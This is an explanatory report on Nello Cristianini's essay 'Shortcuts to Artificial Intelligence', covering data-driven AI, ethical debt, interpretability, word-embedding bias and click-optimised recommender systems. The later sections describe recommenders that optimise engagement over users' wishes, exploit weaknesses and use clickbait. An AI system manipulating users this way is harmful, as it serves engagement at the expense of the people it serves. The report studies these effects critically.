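# Nello Cristianini's "Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence" (2021)

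## The chapter and the change in AI that it describes

Nello Cristianini's *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an essay on how artificial intelligence (AI) came to work and the problems its success has caused. Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath in England, helped build the kind of AI that he criticises. According to The Conversation, he took a degree in physics before turning to computing, and he wrote textbooks with John Shawe-Taylor on support vector machines and kernel methods, which are algorithms for finding patterns in data.

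The essay first circulated as a preprint dated October 2019. On 19 May 2020, AIhub, a website about AI research, published a short summary titled *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence*, which listed the full text as forthcoming. MIT Press published the essay on 24 August 2021 as chapter 2 of Pelillo and Scantamburlo's *Machines We Trust*, a volume on whether and how people can depend on AI. This report follows the preprint.

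### From principles to examples

In November 1958 about 200 people met near London for a conference called "On the Mechanisation of Thought Processes". Cristianini's earlier essay *Are We There Yet?* takes the meeting as a record of the pioneers' aims, which were to understand intelligent behaviour in nature and to create it in machines. Researchers would first discover the principles behind language or vision and then write programs that applied them, much as space engineers start from the laws of physics. Many of them took logical reasoning to be the core of intelligence, and their model case was chess, in which a player examines the possible moves and picks the most promising. People could write explicit rules to give a program the knowledge it needed about its subject.

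Language shows why the plan stalled. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of AI, recalls two sentences that teachers used for decades, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The word "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second. A program cannot tell which is which from grammar alone. It would have to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, and it would need a vast number of similar facts for other sentences. Attempts to write down all this background knowledge failed. In Cristianini's judgment, decades of the rule-based approach produced no viable system for translation or vision.

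Cristianini writes that from the late 1990s, researchers in one domain after another settled for a more practical approach. They collected many examples of the behaviour they wanted, such as images of handwritten digits labelled with the right answers, and let a statistical algorithm find patterns that would reproduce it. The result was data-driven AI, whose behaviour comes from patterns in examples rather than rules written by people. Cristianini's lecture slides, *AI Bias from the Wild*, illustrate the change with the same student task set 25 years apart. In 1994, a supervisor asked about face recognition would have told the student to find a model of the properties of faces and implement it. Now Cristianini tells his own student to find a dataset of ten million faces and train a neural network.

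Cristianini's date for the change, the late 1990s, is open to argument. IBM's speech recognition group was already training statistical models in the 1970s, and by 1984 it had a system that could transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. According to the *Communications of the ACM* column, statistical parsing entered mainstream language research in about 1992. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise says that machine learning emerged in the late 1980s and 1990s. Cristianini also cites IBM's work on translation, from 1990, as an early success, so his date is best read as when the method spread widely. His argument does not depend on the exact year.

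### A change in what counts as success

Cristianini describes the change using the word "paradigm", which he takes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn defines a paradigm as a set of "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions. Students learn from these achievements which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer, often without anyone stating those values explicitly. A paradigm shift occurs when a community adopts new examples and, with them, a new idea of success.

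Cristianini (2014) had already applied this idea to AI in an *AI Communications* article that analysed the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. He linked the replacement of one set of success stories by another to a shift in the field's goals, methods and expectations, and also commented on some earlier transitions. The later essay makes the more pointed claim that AI changed its paradigm by "giving itself permission to take certain shortcuts" and quietly redefined its goals in the process. A program that translated well now counted as a success even if nobody had learned anything about language by building it.

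Whether Kuhn's scheme fits AI is an old question. *Kuhnian paradigms in AI*, an introduction to a set of readings, opens by asking whether such "perhaps over-fashionable" terms are any help. The history in the *Communications of the ACM* column gives a more specific reason for doubt. IBM did not regard its speech work as AI. Pattern recognition had long been a largely separate community, much of it in engineering schools, and as late as 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference found few machine learning specialists who wanted to join its programme committee. On this evidence, a good part of the change took place outside the field called AI, and the new methods came to be called AI afterwards. This weakens the claim that a single community changed its mind. It has less effect on the rest of Cristianini's case, which requires only that researchers made certain choices that worked and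 that later researchers took for granted.

### The thesis and the three shortcuts

Public worry about AI in the late 2010s centred on biased decisions, loss of privacy, manipulation and decisions that nobody could explain. Researchers tended to treat each as a design flaw with its own remedy. Cristianini argues that these problems are connected because they are all "the consequences of those very choices that enabled the field to succeed", and that this will make them difficult to solve.

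He calls the choices shortcuts. A shortcut, in his sense, is a design choice by researchers that avoids a hard or costly problem and still yields a working system. He reviews three and allows that there were others:

- Researchers used statistical correlations in place of theories of how language, vision or human choice works.
- They trained their systems on "data from the wild", meaning data that already existed as a by-product of other activity, in place of data made for the purpose.
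- They read users' behaviour, such as clicks, as a sign of what users want, in place of asking them.

Each shortcut created the need for the next. Working without a theory meant that researchers did not have to understand the phenomenon, but it required enormous numbers of examples. There was no reason to expect these to be easier to obtain than a theory, and Cristianini points out that good data is a major expense in drug testing. Found data removed that expense. A learning system still needs a signal of which outputs are good, and observed behaviour supplied it at almost no cost. He describes the outcome as very nearly a free lunch.

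The chapter traces public worries about AI to the same shortcuts. A system built on correlations cannot give reasons for its decisions. One that learns the meaning of "nurse" from everyday text also picks up the writers' assumptions about nurses. One that learns from clicks cannot tell a preference from a weakness, and all of these systems give an advantage to whoever gathers the most personal data. The chapter expects these faults to be difficult to fix because they have the same source as the system's abilities, whereas an engineer can correct an ordinary bug without changing the rest of the program. This forecast depends on that causal claim, which may hold for one shortcut and fail for another.

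Cristianini does not want to undo the shortcuts. He thinks that without the first, programmers would still be struggling to write rules that distinguish a cat from a dog, and that without the second, they would have had to pay for huge collections of data before knowing whether the data would help.

Cristianini's shortcuts are decisions that people made about how to do research, and they made them because they worked. Readers who know machine learning may take "shortcut" in a different sense, from an influential 2020 paper on "shortcut learning" by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. In that sense, a shortcut is a fault in a trained model, which relies on a cue that works on the test data but fails elsewhere. The usual example is a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them and misses a cow on a beach. Developers would normally be glad to remove such a fault. The two senses are connected,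 because a method that accepts any useful correlation can produce a model that relies on the grass instead of the cow.

### Ethical debt

Cristianini calls the drawbacks of the shortcuts "ethical debt", a term he builds from two older ideas. One is technical debt. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on writing financial software, Cunningham (1992) compared releasing a first, unpolished version to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development, provided the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they don't, every minute they spend working around "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, which can eventually bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

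The other idea is the externality, the economist's word for a cost that falls on a third party with no control over its creation, such as smoke from a factory. Cristianini defines ethical debt as a technical debt whose future costs come from the need to address ethical issues, "such as externalities imposed on the users", rather than from trouble in maintaining the software. Suppose a company trains a program for screening job applications on whatever records it can find, which saves the price of a carefully made dataset. If the program then treats some applicants unfairly, the harm to them is an externality. The debt is the expense of rebuilding the program when the law or public opinion demands fair treatment.

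The example also shows a limit of the debt metaphor. Debtors normally repay what they borrowed, as in Cunningham's case, where the team that hurries loses its own time later. Here the company keeps the savings and the applicants suffer the harm. LLRX's *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?* (2023) summarises the same observation by Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, that the people who incur ethical debt are rarely the ones it harms.

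Cristianini has part of an answer, because his definition includes externalities. But it treats immediate harm to users and later rework by companies as a single debt, when the harm can occur without the rework ever following. Programmers have to deal with the problems their own bad code causes until they fix it, while a recommender system (software that chooses which items to show each user) can go on making money however badly it serves its users. Someone outside the company then has to force it to make the repair. That may be why Cristianini, a computer scientist, expects so much of the repair to come from regulation and new business models.

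Cristianini's case differs from Cunningham's in two further ways. John Allspaw, a software engineer, notes in *Misusing the Metaphor* that Cunningham had explicit decisions in mind. AI researchers did decide openly to use data and signals that were easy to obtain, but they could hardly have quantified the bias or manipulation that followed, and Cristianini grants that he is judging with hindsight. Cunningham also assumed that a rewrite was always possible, whereas Cristianini thinks that some services may have no equivalent that society would accept. Such a debt can be repaid only by giving up the service or some of its accuracy, not by rework.

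Programmers were already using the phrase "ethical debt" before Cristianini presented it as a notion he was introducing. A talk at the QCon London conference in March 2018 was titled *A Young Profession Coping With Ethical Debt*. In *Ethics Landscape*, a talk to software developers on the same theme, Schlossnagle explains the term by analogy with technical debt and says that the profession ran up this debt by ignoring ethical questions. Fiesler and Natalie Garrett brought the term to a wider public in a *WIRED* essay of September 2020. In *AI Ethics*, Fiesler (2022) defines it as the implied cost of not considering social harms now, on the assumption that one can fix them after finding out what they are.

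Schlossnagle and Fiesler use the same words as Cristianini but diagnose the debt differently. For them, a team or company in a hurry incurs it by failing to think ahead, and the cure is to ask harder questions before release. The title of University of Colorado Boulder's *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble* (2021) names this cure. Cristianini attributes the debt to a whole field and its standard methods. A conscientious team that asked every question on Fiesler's list would still need training data, and in most cases it could afford only data from the wild. Zittrain's (2022) "intellectual debt", which builds up when society relies on systems that work without anyone having investigated why, is closer to Cristianini's meaning, at least for the first shortcut.

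### A reviewer's doubt about AI in general

Politi (2022), a philosopher of science, reviewed the whole of *Machines We Trust* in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs* and gave Cristianini's chapter two sentences. They accurately summarise its argument that the field ran up ethical debts in trying to overcome the shortcomings of first-generation AI, and that society bears these debts as lost privacy, unwanted bias and opacity. Politi raises no objection to the chapter itself, but he has doubts about the sort of discussion it belongs to. After comparing two other chapters, he asks whether one can still talk about trustworthy AI "in general".

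One of them, on medicine, recommends "interaction friction". For example, a diagnostic program might offer several answers and let the doctor choose, so that the doctor keeps thinking. Politi replies that the same feature would make a self-driving car useless, or at least no longer self-driving. The other chapter, on robots, recommends exploratory trials in realistic conditions, and he finds it hard to see how anyone would run those on a program that advises doctors. He concludes that AI becomes different things in different uses, and that general guidelines risk being empty. He thinks it would be better to start from particular cases and work towards tentative norms.

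Cristianini is less vulnerable to this than he might seem, because his remedies are already piecemeal. He wants society to decide "domain by domain" where to give up some accuracy for an explanation, or some convenience for consent, and he accepts that a method can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. His diagnosis is general, however, and Politi's advice has some force against it. A face recognition system depends on correlations and found images but need not involve clicks, while a video recommender depends above all on clicks. If the three shortcuts do not always occur together, the harms that Cristianini attributes to them have to be traced to each shortcut separately.

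## Correlations and found data in place of theory

Machine translation, one of the earliest successes of data-driven AI, shows what researchers gave up and gained by taking Cristianini's first two shortcuts.

### Translation without grammar

Early translation programs used rules that described how the grammar and meaning of a sentence in one language correspond to those in another. For English into French, the rules had to specify when "light" is *lumière*, the light from a lamp, and when it is *léger*, the opposite of heavy.

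*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, reported that statistical translators consisted mostly of large phrase tables. A phrase table lists short stretches of text in one language beside candidate translations, with probabilities that developers estimate from documents that exist in both languages. One row might pair "turn on the light" with *allumer la lumière*, and another "a light meal" with *un repas léger*. The program divides a new sentence into stored phrases and looks up the candidates. It then favours the combination whose word sequences are also common in ordinary French, according to a second table of counts. It does not classify "light" as a noun or an adjective, because the neighbouring words in the stored phrase already distinguish the two uses. Developers kept general rules only where they worked better than memorised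 phrases, for example with dates and numbers.

The method translated better when trained on more text. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger recount in *The Rise of Big Data* that IBM trained its system in the 1990s on Canadian parliamentary transcripts in English and French. The results improved and then stalled. Google later used billions of pages of uneven quality, including company websites, European Union documents and scanned books, and produced better translations in 65 languages. Neural networks have since replaced phrase tables, but they also learn from examples without being given a grammar.

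Cristianini sums up the change with a slogan from Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's book on big data, "correlation trumps causation". On a modest reading, it means that a pattern that predicts well can be useful even if nobody knows why it holds. New York City's analysts, for instance, compared records on 900,000 buildings with five years of fires, and used the correlations to decide which overcrowding complaints to inspect first. The share of visits that ended in an order to vacate rose from 13 to 70 per cent. One sign of lower risk was a permit for exterior brickwork. Inspectors can use that to rank buildings even if brickwork prevents no fires, but the correlation doesn't show that issuing more permits would make buildings safer.

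Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, made the much bolder claim that "correlation is enough" and scientists could stop looking for models. His best example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced genetic material from the ocean and found thousands of unknown species. Yet Anderson admits that Venter could say almost nothing about these species beyond guesses based on their resemblance to better-known ones. Those guesses rest on earlier biology, so the example does little to show that theory is dispensable.

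Correlations can also stop holding. Google tested 50 million common search terms against official records of influenza and kept the 45 that together tracked outbreaks best. In late 2012 the system appears to have overestimated the number of cases. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger point out that search habits keep changing and are affected by news reports. Users of such a system can't tell from the search terms alone when people start searching for a different reason. Cristianini calls Anderson's claims provocative and quotes them as a record of the mood at the time. His own argument relies only on the modest reading, since he is describing a practice that spread where the traditional method had failed.

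### Data that nobody had to make

The classic statement of the second shortcut is the article by Halevy and colleagues. In 2006 Google released word counts from a trillion words of web text. The Brown Corpus, which an earlier generation of researchers had used, held one million words with hand-corrected grammatical labels. The web text had no such labels and was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but Halevy and colleagues thought its size more than made up for that.

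"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also explained why translation and speech recognition had gone so well. Although these tasks are harder for a machine than sorting documents by subject, people translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, in news agencies and European institutions and for television captions, and they leave behind both the input and the correct output. People don't routinely label the parts of speech in a sentence, so researchers have to pay skilled annotators, who are slow and often disagree. The article therefore advised researchers to use existing large-scale data instead of hoping for annotated data. Cristianini describes the result less flatteringly as "adapting your needs to whatever data you can find".

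Using found data avoided the large cost of encoding knowledge or labelling examples. Project Halo, an attempt to put the knowledge in a chemistry textbook into a form that a computer could reason with, cost $10,000 a page. At that rate, encoding the trillion pages that the article attributes to the web would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Labelling examples is cheaper than encoding knowledge, but the cost would still have limited how many a team could use. Halevy and colleagues describe a program that fills gaps in photographs with material from other photographs. The algorithm gave poor results with thousands of photographs but did quite well with millions. A team that had to pay for each photograph might well have given up before it had enough to see the improvement.

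### Why the system has no reason to give

In a traditional statistical model, each parameter stands for something the researcher named in advance, such as the effect of a borrower's income on the risk of default. Cristianini notes that most modern machine learning methods instead leave the number and nature of the parameters open until the algorithm has seen the data, and training then sets them to whatever values improve the predictions. If a rejected borrower asks the operator of such a system why, there may be no single parameter that represents income, and the full answer would be the entire calculation together with the data that shaped it. Cristianini expects that models people can understand will often be less accurate, and that society will have to choose between understanding and accuracy.

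Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that expectation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

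No person wrote those rules. An algorithm called CORELS found them by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ sets the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are computationally hard in general, which is one reason developers avoid them, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

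Rudin limits her claim mainly to structured data, which comes in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those systems too. Her evidence therefore barely weakens Cristianini's account of cats, faces and translation, but it matters more for his remedy. People have the strongest claim to a reason in decisions about bail or credit, which usually rest on tables, so explaining those decisions may reduce accuracy only slightly.

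The three-rule model also shows that a system can work from correlations and still be interpretable. Cristianini tends to combine causality and interpretability when he writes of "causal (parametric, interpretable) models". The model's rules are correlations that an algorithm learned from data, and they do not explain why young men are arrested more often. A defendant can nevertheless see exactly how the court's tool reached its prediction and check whether the facts were right. COMPAS, by contrast, was designed by hand by experts but is opaque because of its owner's business model. According to Rudin, people could interpret it if the owner did not keep it secret.

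Many developers prefer to keep the opaque model and add a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the first. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether it is wrong in theirs.

### What embeddings learn about jobs

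Bias has a more direct link to found data. Cristianini tested this link in Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini's *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), a study of word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned from the words that appear near it in text. The researchers used ready-made embeddings for 400,000 words, each represented by 300 numbers, trained on Wikipedia and an archive of news agency reports. To compare two words, they scaled each list to length one, multiplied the matching numbers and added the results. A total near 1 means the words are closely related, and 0 means they are unrelated.

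They chose 62 occupations for which the United Kingdom had reliable employment figures and measured how close each was to a set of male words and a set of female words. The gender association of an occupation had a correlation of 0.57 with the proportion of men in it (they later give the figure as 53 per cent). "Engineer" was on the male side and "nurse" on the female side. However, "secretary" also ranked among the most male occupations, probably because news reports mention so many government secretaries. The embedding reflects how writers use a word, which only partly matches the makeup of the workforce.

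The researchers then tried to remove gender. They subtracted the embedding of "herself" from that of "himself" to obtain a gender direction, **b**, scaled it to length one, and took away from every word **w** the part that lies along it:

**w**⊥ = **w** − (**w** · **b**) **b**

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers per word, with **b** = (1, 0) and "nurse" = (−0.6, 0.8). The first number in "nurse", −0.6, places the word on the female side.

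1. The product **w** · **b** is (−0.6 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.6.
2. Multiplying **b** by this gives (−0.6, 0), the gendered part of the word.
3. Subtracting that part leaves (0, 0.8).
4. Rescaling to length one gives (0, 1).

"Nurse" now has no component in the gender direction. After the researchers applied the same projection to the whole vocabulary, the correlation with employment fell to 0.178, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.167). With only 62 occupations, the true correlation could plausibly be zero or as high as about 0.4. Other tests also showed partial improvement. Male names had been closer to words about work and female names to words about family, and the projection narrowed this gap by 37.5 per cent for one list of names and 66 per cent for a longer one.

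Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender associations can survive such a projection. They examined two published methods of removing gender bias, one of which uses the same kind of projection on a different set of embeddings. They used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words into two groups, based only on the treated embeddings. The groups matched the original gender associations with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before treatment. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The projection had changed one direction out of 300 and left the rest of the embedding largely intact.

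A program that screens job applications using the repaired embeddings could still learn to prefer the words that men tend to use, even without using the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide bias. Their result supports Cristianini's forecast that such faults would be hard to remove, because the same similarities between words that make an embedding useful also encode the stereotype.

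*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much each article in 20 years of the *New York Times* contributed to a word embedding's association of science with men and the arts with women. Many of the articles that strengthened this association were about the work of male scientists, and some were their obituaries. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1 per cent of the total, and training a new embedding reduced the bias score from 1.35 to 0.11, without significantly changing the embedding's ability to complete word analogies. This is good evidence that the bias comes from the found text, and it suggests that careful selection can help. But the score depends heavily on a few rare words, so it can fall a long way while other stereotypes remain.

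Companies train large language models further after the models have learned from found text. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied candidate identities. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. Text that links men with careers would be expected to make models favour men over women, so the later training may have reversed that effect. The source of a model's data is therefore not enough to predict which group it will favour.

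### Repair, and what the law now requires

Cristianini thinks AI would still be stuck without the shortcuts, so he asks only for limits in particular areas. Where people are entitled to a reason for an important decision, the law could permit only models that can provide one, even if they are somewhat less accurate. He thinks society is unlikely to accept this widely. Rudin proposes a milder rule that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A still weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods had performed.

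European law has so far focused on explanations and left the choice of model open. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin noted that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled the question on 27 February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs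 the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The court added that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. Rudin had already criticised such explanations, for example telling an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. These explanations do not help anyone consider circumstances missing from the database. A company can therefore satisfy the ruling and still use a model that nobody fully understands.

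The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. The original starting date was August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems, in some cases until December 2027.

Cristianini proposes looking after the "data supply chain" for found data as carefully as the food supply. This chain is all the steps by which people produce training data, pass it on and build it into AI systems. The embeddings in the occupation study show why these steps matter. Volunteers and journalists wrote the text, researchers turned it into embeddings, and any developer can put these into a program for screening job applications without having seen the original articles. He suggests certificates that state where a data collection came from and which uses it suits. Text that is safe for correcting spelling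 might be unsafe for learning what sensitive words mean.

Part of such a certificate is already feasible. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, trained embeddings on posts from individual Reddit communities. Their method finds words that lie closer to "women" than to "men", or the reverse, and groups them by subject, so an inspector doesn't have to guess in advance which prejudices to look for. The inspector would still have to choose which social groups to compare and decide how much bias is too much for a given use.

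The AI Act addresses a small part of this problem. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content used to train them. They have until 2 August 2027 to do the same for models that were on the market before that date. Under the official template, companies list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Later developers can learn from this roughly where the text came from, but not what it is fit for.

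Found data also has owners, a problem missing from Cristianini's list of harms. Authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that training on books could be fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, which is less than a third of what Project Halo had spent on a single page. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

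## Clicks in place of stated wishes

From data from the wild, a system can learn how people in general write or what faces look like, but not whether a particular user liked what a search engine or shop has just offered. Cristianini notes that many users find it a chore to answer when asked, so designers relied instead on clicks and similar behaviour, which they call implicit feedback.

### From search to recommendation

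Cristianini's earliest example is *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines* (1996), in which Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims described a search engine that improved with use. They chose to "simply record which hits people follow" rather than ask people which results were good. Each result came with a detailed abstract, so they thought people who clicked probably knew what they would get. A click is decent evidence of relevance only if the summary is accurate, because a misleading headline can also draw clicks to irrelevant pages.

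Joachims refined the method in *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* (2002). People tend to click on results near the top whatever their quality, so he compared each clicked result with the ones the user had passed over. Suppose someone clicks on the first, third and seventh results. Presumably the third looked better than the second, and the seventh looked better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first result reveals no preference, because no result was above it. Joachims then used a version of the support vector machine, an algorithm on which Cristianini wrote textbooks, to learn a ranking that agreed with as many of these comparisons as possible.

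Shops were already using similar evidence without a search query. Amazon had its "people who bought this also bought" feature from the late 1990s, and researchers proposed implicit feedback for recommender systems in 1998. Cristianini calls the shift from retrieval to recommendation "very subtle", because both rely on the same techniques. The purpose, however, changed. Someone who looks up the time of a train has set a task, and a good answer ends the visit. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, point out that a user's departure can count as a success for a search engine. Someone who opens a video app may have asked for nothing in particular, and a company that sells advertising earns more the longer that person stays. A system can therefore use the same records of behaviour to learn what people want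 it to do or, in Cristianini's words, "what it can make us do".

### When the click is the wrong target

A misaligned proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that departs from the goal when a system optimises it. Burr and colleagues model a recommender system as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In simplified form, the expected utility of showing item *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome).

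P is the probability of each outcome if the system shows the item, and U is the value the designer assigns to that outcome. If the designer gives a click the value 1 and every other outcome 0, the sum reduces to P(click | *a*), which does not represent whether the user was glad to have clicked.

An invented example with two videos shows the effect:

| | Clicks per 100 showings | Satisfied viewers per 100 showings | Share of clickers satisfied |
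|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Video B | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |

The system scores A at 0.12 and B at 0.08, so it shows A. Over 10,000 showings, A brings 1,200 clicks and 300 satisfied viewers, while B would have brought 800 clicks and 700 satisfied viewers. Showing A therefore gets the company 400 more clicks but satisfies 400 fewer viewers.

Clicks ranked the two videos wrongly because the share of clickers who were satisfied differed between them. If the share had been the same for both, even if low, clicks would have ranked them correctly. In a large catalogue, a system that selects for clicks also tends to pick the items whose appeal most exceeds their value, such as those with misleading titles.

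### Preferences and weaknesses

Some unsatisfying clicks are mistakes. Burr and colleagues worry more about clicks that people cannot resist making. Two people might each watch an hour of poker videos every night, one of whom enjoys them while the other is trying to give up gambling. If their records are identical, no algorithm that learns from those records alone can treat them differently.

Burr and colleagues give two examples to suggest that this happens in practice. In the first, data from Moment, an app that tracks phone use, and the campaign Time Well Spent showed that people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64 per cent regretted using it. The second is a 2012 experiment by Cristianini and two colleagues on news stories from outlets including the BBC. They trained a program on pairs of stories from the same section and day, one popular and one less so, using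 only the title and a short description. They then used the resulting model of BBC readers to rank 33 outlets by appeal. The *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* all ranked above the BBC.

Burr and colleagues ask why those readers don't read the tabloids instead. They suggest that people may not seek out such stories but cannot resist them when they appear. That is plausible, but neither example establishes it. People who install an app to track their phone use probably worry about it more than most. A reader may also choose the BBC for its reliability, which a model trained on headlines cannot measure, and then click on its lightest story.

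The claim that a system cannot tell preferences from weaknesses holds when the system learns only from clicks, but companies can collect other evidence, such as survey answers or whether people return. Burr and colleagues doubt that better inference would settle every case, because people may not know their own goals and may not even have a "real goal or intention" to discover.

In their framework, influence is not always harmful. They call it trading when a recommendation serves both the user and the company, and nudging when it works through the user's mental shortcuts, whether that helps or harms the user. They count clickbait as deception and an advertisement that nobody can skip as mild coercion. They apply these categories to single choices, but they are more concerned that many such choices could change the person who makes them.

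They describe this as a feedback loop. A reader clicks on articles that fit her politics, and the system recommends more of the same. She takes this selection as a fair sample of opinion and adjusts her beliefs. She then clicks on slightly more extreme articles, and the system uses those clicks to update its model again. A similar loop could affect what she values. If a site rewards her visits, she comes back more often, and the system learns from each visit how to reward her, perhaps to the point of addiction.

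Feeds clearly adapt to users, sometimes very quickly. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes research by Amnesty International in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. It is harder to show that feeds change users. In 2018, Burr and colleagues found the evidence on social media addiction insufficient. They also cite a study by Facebook researchers in which the news feed reduced people's exposure to opposing views only slightly, and less than their own choice of friends did.

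### The cost of constant observation

A company that relies on implicit feedback instead of asking people what they want has to keep observing them, and the observations can reveal things they never meant to disclose. Burr and colleagues cite research that inferred sexual orientation, ethnicity and political views from Facebook "likes". Some businesses have experimented with recording keystrokes and mouse movements.

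Cristianini illustrates the harm to privacy with two scandals. In June 2013, newspapers reported that a programme called Prism gave American intelligence agencies access to emails, live chats and search histories held by internet companies. Later reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook users' information to infer their psychological traits and target electoral advertisements. Prism fits his argument only in part, since an email service must store messages even if it learns nothing from them. Cambridge Analytica fits better, because it treated ordinary online behaviour as evidence of how to influence people.

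Profiles of this kind can affect what people buy. Burr and colleagues cite online studies of 3.5 million people, in which messages matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. But votes are probably harder to change than purchases, and Cristianini offers no evidence that Cambridge Analytica changed any votes.

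### What experiments on feeds have found

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) to test whether what users click on differs from what they say they want. They pre-registered the audit, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and *PNAS Nexus* published it in 2025.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person under its usual ranking, which ordered tweets by predicted engagement, such as retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about each tweet. The chronological set served as a baseline because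 people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain anger, and only the excess in the ranked feed is due to the algorithm.

The effects below are the ranked feed's differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
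|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to Cristianini's argument. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, although Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for people's preferences overall, but a misaligned one for political tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit recorded their reactions at a single point in time.

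Those reactions may not last. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Participants given a chronological feed for three months spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment cannot capture how ranking affects what people write. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, users may write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too.

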